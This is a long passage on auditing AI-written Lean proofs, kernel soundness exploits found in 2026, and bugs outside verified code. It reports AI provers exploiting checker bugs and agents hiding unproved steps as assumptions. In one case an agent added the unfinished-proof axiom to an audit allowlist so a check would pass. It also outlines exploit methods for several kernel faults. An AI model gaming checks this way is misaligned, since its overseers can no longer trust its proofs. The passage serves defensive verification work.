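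The audit is reliable only if Lean's logic is sound, comparator works correctly, its sandbox holds, and the checkers don't all have bugs that accept the same false proof. The auditor must also have written the right statement in the challenge.

SafeVerify, a separate tool, has the same purpose. It checks whether a candidate file proves a given formal statement, and it also replays the proof. Replaying takes time, which matters to companies that check millions of proofs while training a model. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster service built by the AI company Axiom Math. The service rejects unfinished proofs, additional axioms, altered statements and `unsafe` declarations. However, it does not replay proofs, so an unchecked theorem added through Lean's internals can get past it.

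On 1,000 of the company's own requests, the service typically took less than a second, about a tenth of SafeVerify's time and a ninety-ninth of comparator's. Xin and colleagues consider the omitted attack rare in AI-generated proofs. That may be true today, but a model could learn the attack if it is rewarded in training for whatever the checker accepts. The trade-off hardly matters for a policy engine, because its developers check the main theorems once per release and comparator would typically take under 100 seconds, based on those figures.

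### Can interactive proving withstand a hostile author?

There is a serious argument that a finished proof can't be audited. Proof assistants let authors define notation, write tactics and run programs while the project builds. Honest authors use these features to write shorter and clearer proofs, but a hostile author can use them to mislead the reader about what the kernel checked, for instance by giving a familiar symbol another meaning. The kernel may then work perfectly and confirm a different theorem from the one the reader thinks was proved. Adding more checks inside the same project doesn't solve the problem, because the author's code can interfere with those too.

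The argument is right about the editor marks, `#print axioms` and lean4checker, which all run in an environment the author has influenced. It is much weaker against comparator, because the auditor has already fixed the statement and the author can submit only a finished proof, in a format without notation or tactics. The author could pass off a false theorem only by breaking the sandbox or by finding a fault in comparator or in every checker it runs.

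The challenge needs more care for control software than for mathematics. A theorem that `approve` never exceeds the budget mentions `approve`, so the challenge must contain the engine's code as well as the specification. If an AI system wrote both the engine and the proof, the auditor has to include some AI-written code in the trusted file. They must check that this code contains no notation, tactics or compiler instructions from the AI, and that the specification uses only definitions they have read and understood. They don't have to work out whether the code is correct, because the theorem establishes this.

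### What has gone wrong with AI-written proofs

The manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones but doesn't explain why. A good reason is that a system that has learned to get proofs accepted succeeds just as well with an invalid proof that exploits a gap in the checks as with a valid one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and nobody can tell whether the proof is valid unless someone reads it.

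Until Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0, a bug in one of Lean's proof-search commands could make a proof appear to succeed when no theorem had passed the usual kernel check, and without the usual warning about an unfinished proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one for a problem in the benchmark miniF2F and two for problems in PutnamBench.

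Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but list this bug among the problems it does not address. Going by the manual's description, though, comparator should catch such a case, because it replays the theorem from the exported data, and here there was no properly checked theorem to export. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward, so they recommend the strictest possible checks during training.

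Most of their study is about theorem statements. They ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Many are only warnings that a person still has to assess, and some concern copies of the same problem. But 398 come with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample, an unsound axiom or contradictory assumptions. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove but never applies, because its assumptions can't all be true.

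Another common hazard was subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean stops at zero. The same mistake could affect a specification that requires a payment monitor to keep `budget - spent` from falling below zero. Lean calculates `100 - 130` as 0, so every monitor satisfies the requirement, including one that approves every payment.

Longer projects have more places where a missing step can be hidden. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 126,367-line Lean proof of a result in quantum computing, written by AI agents. On 29 April 2026, 114 of the 283 definitions and theorems in the project's plan were incomplete, although only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`. In some cases, agents had turned a difficult step into an assumption of the theorem, so its proof compiled but anyone who used the theorem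 would have to prove that step. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of explicit gaps rose to ten before it fell to zero.

An early version of the main theorem had even assumed its own conclusion. The equivalent for the payment check is:

```lean
theorem engineIsSafe (assumed : WithinBudget) : WithinBudget :=
  assumed
```

This proof is valid, but it assumes its own conclusion, that the engine is safe. `#print axioms` reports no axioms, and lean4checker reports no errors. The comparator tool would reject the proof if the challenge stated `WithinBudget` without the assumption.

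Lu and colleagues added one script that compares a theorem's assumptions with its conclusion and another that searches for names agents tended to give unproved steps. When they later ran the second script on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none in versions after 11 May, the day the script became a compulsory check. In one automated repair session, an agent added the axiom for unfinished proofs to an audit's lists of permitted axioms so that a failing check would pass. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, before it reached the main version of the project.

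The finished library passed an axiom audit, and the team used comparator to check the main theorem against a separate challenge file. One of the mathematicians behind the original result then reviewed the theorem's statement and worked with the team to trace its definitions down to Lean's basic operations.

An assumption is not always a fault. *Ripple* (Chen and Huang, 2026), a large AI-written Lean library about computing with chemical reactions, contains a lemma with no `sorry` that still depends on a mathematical bound the library does not prove. Chen and Huang disclose this and obtain their main result about the number in question by another route. But an auditor who checked only the lemma's axioms could not distinguish it from an unconditional result.

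### Separate accounts for the prover and the gatekeeper

The same concerns apply to languages without dependent types. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove properties of distributed systems in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Their pipeline applies two automatic checks to each proof. The first compares the submission with the original task and rejects any change to the existing program or specification, so the agent can only add to them. The second rejects any new instruction for Verus to accept a claim without proof.

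The agent also can't approve its own work. The prover, a reviewing model and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper run under three separate user accounts. Only the gatekeeper can add a proof to the main version of the project, and only if the automatic checks and the reviewer have both accepted it. The gatekeeper records each verdict in a signed log that the prover can read but not change. An agent in this arrangement could not have edited a list of permitted axioms that belonged to the gatekeeper.

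A proof that passes both checks can still be worthless. In one task, the prover had to show that a protocol for electing a leader among a group of computers never produces two leaders in the same term. The prover first claimed that this was false and described ten steps that led to two leaders. The reviewer, which had not seen the prover's earlier conversation, found that the first step was impossible. The prover then proved the theorem, but the proof showed that no computer in a group of two or more could even become a candidate. The theorem was true only because such a group could never elect a leader, so its valid proof gives no assurance about a protocol that works.

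The defence is the same as against a policy engine that refuses every request: prove at least one positive case beside each prohibition.

### What a clean list of axioms leaves out

An axiom audit examines the logic, but much of what determines a program's behaviour is outside it. For example, the attribute `extern` is an instruction to the compiler and adds no statement that a proof could depend on, so it never appears as an axiom. The table shows the output of `#print axioms` for the safety theorem about `permits`, with the faults from earlier examples.

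| Fault in the running program | In the theorem's list of axioms? | Where an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The C function `permits_c` approves an amount above four billion | No | The `extern` attribute in the source code |
| The opaque constant `hidden` contains a forged payment of 70 | No | The words `unsafe` and `implemented_by` in the source code |
| The partial loop `serve` passes on the old total | No | The word `partial`, or the command `#print opaques` |
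| The program uses the false axiom `allPermitted` to build an approved call | No, if the theorem's proof does not use it | The word `axiom`, or `#print axioms` on the function that builds the call |

comparator does not help with these faults either, because it checks the same theorem more strictly.

The last row is a reason to run `#print axioms` on the program's starting function as well as on its theorems. The command then follows every function that the program calls and lists the axioms they use, but it misses any axiom that appears only in the hidden body of a partial function, such as `serve`. A text search for the word `axiom` finds the missed declarations in the project's own files, unless a macro generates them.

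In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms and unfinished proofs that a theorem depends on, along with any definitions that Rocq accepted while the termination, positivity or universe checks were off. A separate program, `rocqchk`, rechecks the compiled files, much as lean4checker does, although it shares much of its code with Rocq's kernel. Neither Rocq tool examines the OCaml code that a programmer has substituted for a Rocq definition.

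Isabelle, which is not dependently typed, lets users write oracles, programs that create theorems without a proof. It records an oracle's name in every theorem derived from that oracle's results. The command `thm_oracles` displays these names, including the one that marks a skipped proof. It does not list ordinary axioms, so an auditor has to look for those separately.

Dafny, a programming language whose verifier sends proofs to an automatic solver, comes closest to an audit of the program. The command `dafny audit` lists the places in the source code where the verifier assumes something without proof. These include assumptions inside functions, declarations without a body, methods that may run forever, and claims about what foreign code does. It would flag a foreign function like `permits_c` if the programmer had stated what the function returns. Lean's four checks include nothing similar,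 so an auditor has to combine several tools to get an equivalent.

### An audit list for a policy engine

The following list assumes a payment engine in Lean, with proofs that an AI system wrote. The first five items concern the proof:

1. Have a person write or review the specification, and keep it in a separate file with the engine's code. This is practical for a real policy, as LEANGUARD's few hundred lines of rules show. If custom notation is involved, read the statement in its expanded form, which some external checkers can print.
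2. Look for empty theorems. Show that at least one realistic request satisfies all the assumptions of each theorem, and prove that the engine approves some requests as well as refusing others.
3. Run comparator with Lean's kernel and nanoda, and permit only the three axioms described above.
4. Keep the specification, the list of permitted axioms and the audit scripts under an account that the AI system cannot write to. If it asks to change any of them, a person should decide.
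5. Repeat the audit after every change to the engine, its libraries or the version of Lean. A proof about last month's code says nothing about today's.

The other items concern the program:

6. Search the engine and its libraries for `axiom`, `sorry`, `unsafe`, `partial`, `implemented_by` and `extern`, and for code that runs during compilation. Lean's own library needs many replacements, so compare the results with a list for that version of Lean and review everything else by hand.
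7. Run `#print axioms` on the starting function and on every function that a partial loop calls.
8. Test each replacement against the definition it replaces, especially at the edges. For `permits_c`, the test amounts should include 0, 40, 41, 4,294,967,295 and 4,294,967,336. The last of these exposes the 32-bit error.
9. Find every place that calls `pay`. If any code other than `dispatch` can reach it, the type of approved calls protects nothing.
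10. Build the program that will run from the reviewed files on a clean machine. Keep the AI system's proofs in files that the program does not import, so that their tactics never run during this build.
11. Send the finished program a forbidden request, an invalid one and one that makes the engine miss its deadline, and confirm that no payment goes out. This tests the compiled engine together with the code around it, which no theorem in the audit covers.

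## How far can the proof checker itself be trusted?

Every audit of a Lean proof ultimately relies on a kernel, so a fault in the kernel invalidates all the earlier checks, even if the list of axioms looks normal. In 2026, people working with AI models found several such faults.

### Why faults should be rare

Lean's kernel is small enough for experts to read all of its code, and it checks every theorem in every Lean project, so someone would probably soon notice a mistake that affected ordinary proofs.

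Lean also stores finished proofs as data, which lets independent kernels such as Chris Bailey's nanoda repeat the check. Suppose two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a particular bad proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura defended Lean by arguing that an exploit would have to defeat every kernel at once. In June, Lean (2026) added that a disagreement between two independent kernels can reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

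The calculation assumes that the faults are unrelated and that the bad proof turns up by chance. Someone looking for a fault can try many proofs and keep the one that works.

### January: a damaged number

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), the first exploit of the year, used an unchecked coercion to create a damaged natural number in memory and pass it directly to the kernel. The kernel compares natural numbers with built-in routines to save time, and according to these routines the damaged number was neither greater than a certain limit nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and `#print axioms` listed only `propext`, one of the three standard axioms.

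Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof. SafeVerify loads Lean's stored files, which can preserve the damaged number as it was in memory. The comparator tool rejected the proof because its text export turned the damaged number into an ordinary one, and the proof doesn't work for that number.

SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours. The tool was supposed to reject `unsafe` definitions, but it checked for them only after replaying the proof, and the replay skips them. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued in the same discussion that the kernel can't guard against this kind of input. It assumes that every object it receives comes from Lean's own constructors, and checking each one would be impractical. He suspected that Rocq's kernel has the same weakness.

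### March: a search for contradictions

In March, Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search proof checkers for contradictions. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts had given the model more precise tips about where to look in Rocq, so the result is weak evidence that Lean was safer.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because of periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, where many features interact. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel to make it faster and introduced some soundness bugs.

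Stérin's result for Lean did not hold for long. It showed that one model, with the guidance it had, found no fault that month.

### July: the Collatz "disproof"

Patrick Hulin found the first of July's two faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not check whether the hidden body of an opaque constant contained free variables, which are placeholders for values that are assumed but not supplied. The release notes for version 4.32.1 from Lean (2026), dated 22 July, describe the danger as limited. To exploit the fault, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator.

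The second fault was more serious. It concerned nested inductive types, which are data types that occur inside another type in their own definition. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
structure Tagged (α : Type) (tag : Nat) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree
```

A `Tagged` value contains an item of type `α`. The number `tag` is a phantom parameter, meaning that it is part of the type but no field uses it. To process `Tree`, the kernel makes its own copy of `Tagged` for trees. This copy has a single field, `value : Tree`, and omits the tag, which is 5 here. The kernel checked the copy but not the 5, so an expression with a type error could replace the 5 and make the kernel accept a proof of False.

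Ordinary source code could not trigger the fault, because Lean checks the tag before it sends a declaration to the kernel. But a program that runs during compilation can skip that check and send the declaration directly to the kernel.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no `sorry`, but it exploited the kernel fault. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to de Moura's account, which is quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

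comparator could not stop this exploit. In January, exporting the proof as text had removed the damaged number. This time the faulty expression was an ordinary part of the exported data, and comparator passed it to the kernel that failed to check it.

Kumar's proof also passed a second checker, a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda does check phantom parameters, which should have helped, but that version had an unrelated fault. When it checked projections, the operations that extract one field from a record, it did not verify the name of the record's type. The position that Lean's kernel ignored contained an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

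Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation: models that could find such faults had recently become available.

### August: one fault in two kernels

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list several more kernel fixes, including one for a second fault that affected comparator users unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed two faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models.

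One involved a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped expressions that had passed the test. If A matched B and B matched C, it treated A and C as equal, even where the direct test would have failed. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False. nanoda rejected both, according to the notes for 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026).

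The other fault matters most for de Moura's argument. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and their equality would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to check whether a type is a proposition. When it could not finish simplifying the expression involved, it should have reported an error, but it treated the type as ordinary data and allowed the extraction. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

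| Fixed in | Mistake in Lean's kernel | Result of other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Allowed free variables in the hidden body of an opaque constant | comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Did not check phantom parameters in nested types | Passed comparator, and an old nanoda because of a separate fault |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Missed some types that could turn out to be propositions | Affected comparator unless a checker such as nanoda ran as well |
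| 4.33.1, 21 August | Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Mistook some propositions for ordinary data | nanoda accepted the false proof |

The same releases also fixed a fault in the runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs, including the kernel. The finding Trail of Bits published in September was not a kernel fault.

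### What survives of the argument from several checkers

De Moura argues in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because Kumar's proof needed a different bug in each of two implementations. That is a fair reading of the July case, since the latest version of nanoda already had the fix and would have caught the proof.

The August case is harder to reconcile with the argument. Two kernels written by different programmers contained the same mistake, so one exploit worked against both. Anyone who writes a Lean checker has to reproduce the behaviour of the official kernel, so two authors can easily overlook the same rare case.

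Some checkers share code as well. Carneiro's lean4lean is derived from the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". It had the July fault for this reason, but Lean's developers believe it did not have the August fault that nanoda shared. So a closely related checker can still catch some faults, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

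De Moura is literally right that an exploit has to defeat every kernel the auditor runs, but an auditor who runs two kernels is protected only by those two. Each extra checker adds less protection than the simple multiplication suggests, but it still adds some. For example, nanoda rejected both exploits based on the equality fault. An attacker who faces several checkers has to find either a mistake they all share or separate mistakes that a single proof can exploit.

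### Is Lean's kernel too large?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responds to the Collatz case by criticizing large kernels. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Isabelle has a smaller kernel than Lean. When a user defines a data type such as `Tree`, a program outside Isabelle's kernel constructs it from more basic concepts and proves its properties one step at a time. If that program has a bug, the definition may fail, but the kernel won't accept a false theorem. Lean's kernel processes data types itself, so a missing check in that code can allow a proof of `False`.

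The history of Lean 4 supports the criticism. Carneiro lists three features that the developers added to the kernel for speed: arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections. The exploits of 2026 involved all three. Hanson's damaged number caused an error in the arithmetic, Kumar's proof used nested types, and the August fault that nanoda shared allowed an illegitimate projection.

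Moving these features out of the kernel would make proofs longer and slower to check, and existing projects might need changes. Lean's current design also has the advantage of keeping the proof, so independent checkers such as nanoda can recheck it. A small kernel does not ensure this by itself, since some systems with small kernels keep only the finished theorem and leave an independent checker with nothing to recheck unless they also record the proof.

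Lean's developers have kept these features in the kernel. The postmortem describes the July fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. In the notes for version 4.32.2, the developers promise to invest more in testing, in strengthening the existing checkers and in new independent ones (Lean, 2026). Later releases added checks that should stop some faults even when another part of the kernel is wrong. For example, the kernel creates a recursor, the basic operation behind structural recursion, for each data type. It used to accept these recursors without checking them, but it now verifies that each recursor's type matches the way it computes. The exploits of the equality fault depended on such a mismatch.

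This is a reasonable short-term response, because it protects existing projects without breaking them. But it leaves Paulson's question open. Every added check puts more code in the kernel, although a check that only rejects declarations can't make the kernel accept a false proof.

### Testing checkers against each other

The Lean Kernel Arena runs Lean checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. In a discussion that Rute started, Breitner reported that the arena had five checkers in February 2026, three of them complete. By late November it had 36 entries, including some in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones.

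| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 |

Rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient but does not threaten soundness. nanoda declined two valid tests because it doesn't support everything in them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena counts any failure by nanoda, including a crash, as a rejection, so its score on invalid proofs may be slightly too high. Nine of the Arena's 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six.

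Lean Kernel Arena has fewer independent checkers than entries, because some entries are versions of the same program. *Checker "nanobruijn"*, for example, describes a program that began as a copy of nanoda, while *Checker "kiota"* describes one written from scratch. An auditor who has already used Lean's kernel and nanoda would learn more from a third checker that was written from scratch.

A perfect score also can't show how a checker will handle a new problem, because the test suite is made up largely of known ones. The suite includes cases that closely resemble the July and August faults, and the main checkers now reject those cases, which confirms the repairs. But in June, Lean's official kernel still had all the faults in the table of July and August fixes, because nobody had yet written tests for them.

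The Arena also shows that a second check is practical. The official kernel checks all of mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and nanoda takes about 16. A policy engine's proofs are much smaller than mathlib.

### Proving a checker correct

Testing can't rule out every mistake, but a proof about the checker's code could. Such a proof is the long-term aim of Lean4Lean, which combines the checker lean4lean with a formal description of Lean's logic. Because Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean, he can use Lean to prove theorems about it. In his tests, the checker ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of mathlib.

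He has proved that parts of the checker follow the formal rules, and the work exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which has since been fixed. The largest gap is in inductive types. lean4lean can process them, but the formal theory doesn't yet specify which definitions are valid. The July fault was in this part of the kernel, and lean4lean had copied it. A complete proof would have exposed the mistake, because it would have required showing that the kernel checks every phantom parameter.

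MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, formalizes Rocq's theory in Rocq and includes a verified kernel. But the kernel's correctness proof has to assume that every computation in the theory ends.

This assumption is necessary because, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If Rocq could prove that all its computations end, it could also prove that its logic contains no proof of False, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same limit applies to Lean. A proof of Lean's consistency inside Lean would not be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

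Gödel's theorem limits only part of what a user wants to know:

- **Are the rules of the logic consistent?** A proof has to rely on assumptions from outside the system. Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean's rules were consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with certain very large infinite sets. That proof no longer applies directly, because Lean 4 changed the rules.
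- **Does the checker follow the rules?** Gödel's theorem does not prevent a complete proof of this. The user still has to trust whatever checks that proof, along with the compiler and the hardware.

The kernel faults of July and August were mistakes in code, so a proof that the checker follows its rules would address that kind of fault. Lean4Lean and MetaRocq don't remove the need for trust, but both can limit it to a written set of rules.

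### Honest proofs and deliberate searches

How much these faults matter depends on where a proof comes from. According to the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), Selsam's discoveries required deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for a project that processes only its own code. Similarly, an honest author could have triggered the July fault only by accidentally bypassing Lean's normal checks and then including a type error in one particular place.

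A kernel fault is therefore very unlikely to compromise a proof written in good faith. When a policy engine's own developers wrote the proofs, a mistake in the specification is much more likely.

In the month between versions 4.32.1 and 4.33.1, Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness faults. Several people found such faults independently, most of them with AI assistance, and at least two faults affected users of comparator, the strictest available method. Someone with access to a strong AI model who deliberately searched for a fault that summer had a good chance of finding one. The fixes make the next search harder, but nobody knows how many faults remain. It would be encouraging if new searches turned up only known faults.

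Proofs written by AI systems can belong in either group. A model that writes one proof for a cooperative developer is unlikely to find a kernel fault by accident. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof amounts to a search for such faults.

A developer who uses a model trained this way should add a third checker that shares no code with Lean's kernel or nanoda, keep all three up to date, and recheck old proofs after each soundness fix. Kumar's proof passed two checkers on 25 July, but updating either one is enough to expose it.

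## What can still go wrong when the proof is sound?

Even with perfect checkers, a proof covers only the code and the property in its theorem. Researchers who tested several verified programs found crashes, wrong answers and security holes, all outside the verified code.

### An attack on a verified compression library

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems is, with simplified names:

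```lean
theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if the data is smaller than a gigabyte, compressing it at any level and then decompressing it returns the original.

An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break the library with Anthropic's Claude. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might otherwise have given up early on code it believed to be correct. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes, for about 19 hours. It also used tools that report illegal memory access and hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

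In 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory error in the library's compiled Lean code. But four inputs caused crashes, and the post traces the problems to two faults.

One was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, which let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for information about the array. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the fault. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a repair was pending.

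The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. No theorem in lean-zip covered this parser. It accepted the size given in the header without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop, which allows a denial of service, an attack that makes a program unavailable. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

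The round-trip theorem remained true throughout. It applies only to data that `compress` produced, but an attacker can send any data. The theorem is also a weak specification on its own, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Further proofs in lean-zip about the compression format rule this out.

The tools found no memory errors in the Lean code, which is encouraging but only a weak test of the theorems. This is because the tools mostly look for crashes and illegal memory access, and Lean prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems.

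A payment monitor written in Lean uses the same runtime. If it let an agent's request determine how many bytes to read from a file, the agent could have triggered the overflow, whatever theorems had been proved about the monitor.

### Two older studies

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. It reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

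CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq, did much better. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study as reporting that about six years of processor time exposed no wrong code from the development version of early 2011. CompCert also had none of the middle-stage bugs that the researchers found in every other compiler they tested. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* points out that CompCert's faults were in the front end, which had no proof at the time.

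Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
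- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified prototypes, but none in the verified protocols, after more than eight months of searching. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs evidently prevented a real class of errors. Sixteen bugs are too few for reliable percentages, and the study left out faults in the operating system and hardware.

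### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. A duplicated network packet could therefore make it carry out the same request twice. A payment monitor with this gap might pay 30 twice for one purchase, and a theorem that no single payment exceeds 40 would still hold. Similarly, LEANGUARD allowed disputed calls because no formal rule covered them.

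Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications and proving that they have the properties people expect. They also suggest verifying a program that relies on the specification. For example, a developer could try to prove that a shop's accounts balance, assuming the payment service meets its specification. The proof would fail where the same request might run twice, which would reveal the missing requirement.

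The cost is a second formal description and a second proof, and both descriptions can omit the same thing.

### When part of the program has no proof

The shim bugs came from ordinary assumptions about networks. Verdi's server relied on a single read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a packet twice. They applied the duplicate too, so an old value could replace a newer one.

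Another of Verdi's bugs allowed command injection. A client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break followed by the text of another request. The server treated this as two requests and then answered later requests incorrectly.

The same mistake could defeat a payment monitor. Suppose the monitor approves a payment of 30 with a note to the recipient, and unverified code sends each payment to the payment service as one line of text. If the agent puts a line break and a second payment instruction in the note, the service receives two instructions. The monitor approved only the first, so its theorem is still true.

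A developer can extend the proof to such code, or test it. The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For the payment monitor, comparable tests would send a request twice, split a request across two packets, drop the reply and restart the monitor halfway through a payment.

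Verifying the code would give a stronger guarantee but take more work, because the proof needs a model of the network or disk. That model can also be wrong. If it leaves out duplicate packets, and the programmer overlooked them too, the proof won't reveal the resulting bug. The fix for lean-zip's parser is simply to compare the size in the header with the size of the file.

### When the compiler, runtime or hardware is wrong

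A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program. CompCert, a verified C compiler, could replace the one Lean normally uses, but Lean's translation into C would remain unverified, as would the runtime that contained the heap overflow.

Two other projects compile languages closer to Lean. CakeML is a version of the programming language ML with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. The proof extends from the source program to machine code and includes automatic memory management. CertiCoq compiles functions written in Rocq into C code that CompCert can compile, so the proofs about the two compilers can be combined.

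Neither compiles Lean, so a developer would have to rewrite the policy engine in ML or Rocq and redo its proofs, or verify a translation from Lean. Verified compilers also tend to offer fewer optimizations, because each optimization needs a proof, so the compiled program may be slower. Calls to the network or a payment service still depend on assumptions about foreign code. CakeML's correctness theorem also permits a program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so it would not have ruled out lean-zip's denial of service.

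The machine code runs on a processor, which can also fail. Engineers can prove that a processor's design follows its manual, but a manufacturing defect or a stray electrical charge can still change a 0 to a 1. To guard against this, a monitor for large payments could run on two separate computers, with a payment going through only if both approve it. This roughly doubles the cost of running the monitor, makes outages more likely, and doesn't protect against a mistake in the program that both computers run.

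### The case for proving that AI systems are safe

Some researchers want to extend the guarantee from what a program does to what happens in the world as a result. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI system more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. An untrusted AI system can search for the proofs, because a small checker can verify them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python.

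Their plan begins with proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Special hardware would run only such code. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The AI system would not design the virus without a proof that the design was safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would also require safety proofs, so an attacker would have to get past several independent barriers.

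The argument about intelligence is correct for a consistent logic, but a checker is a program, and in 2026 AI models helped people find several ways to make Lean's checker accept invalid proofs. The larger difficulty is that the proofs would have to cover claims about biology, such as "This DNA is safe for humans," as well as claims about a computer, such as "This user has logged in with valid credentials."

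### Rice's theorem and programs built to be provable

Hardware that runs only provably safe programs may seem to conflict with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as returning 0 for every input. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

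The reason is the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program ever sends a payment above 40. Given any program p and input x, one could write:

```text
suspect:
  run p on x, with no access to payments
  then pay 70
```

`suspect` makes the forbidden payment if and only if p finishes on x. The procedure would therefore determine whether p finishes, which no procedure can do for all programs.

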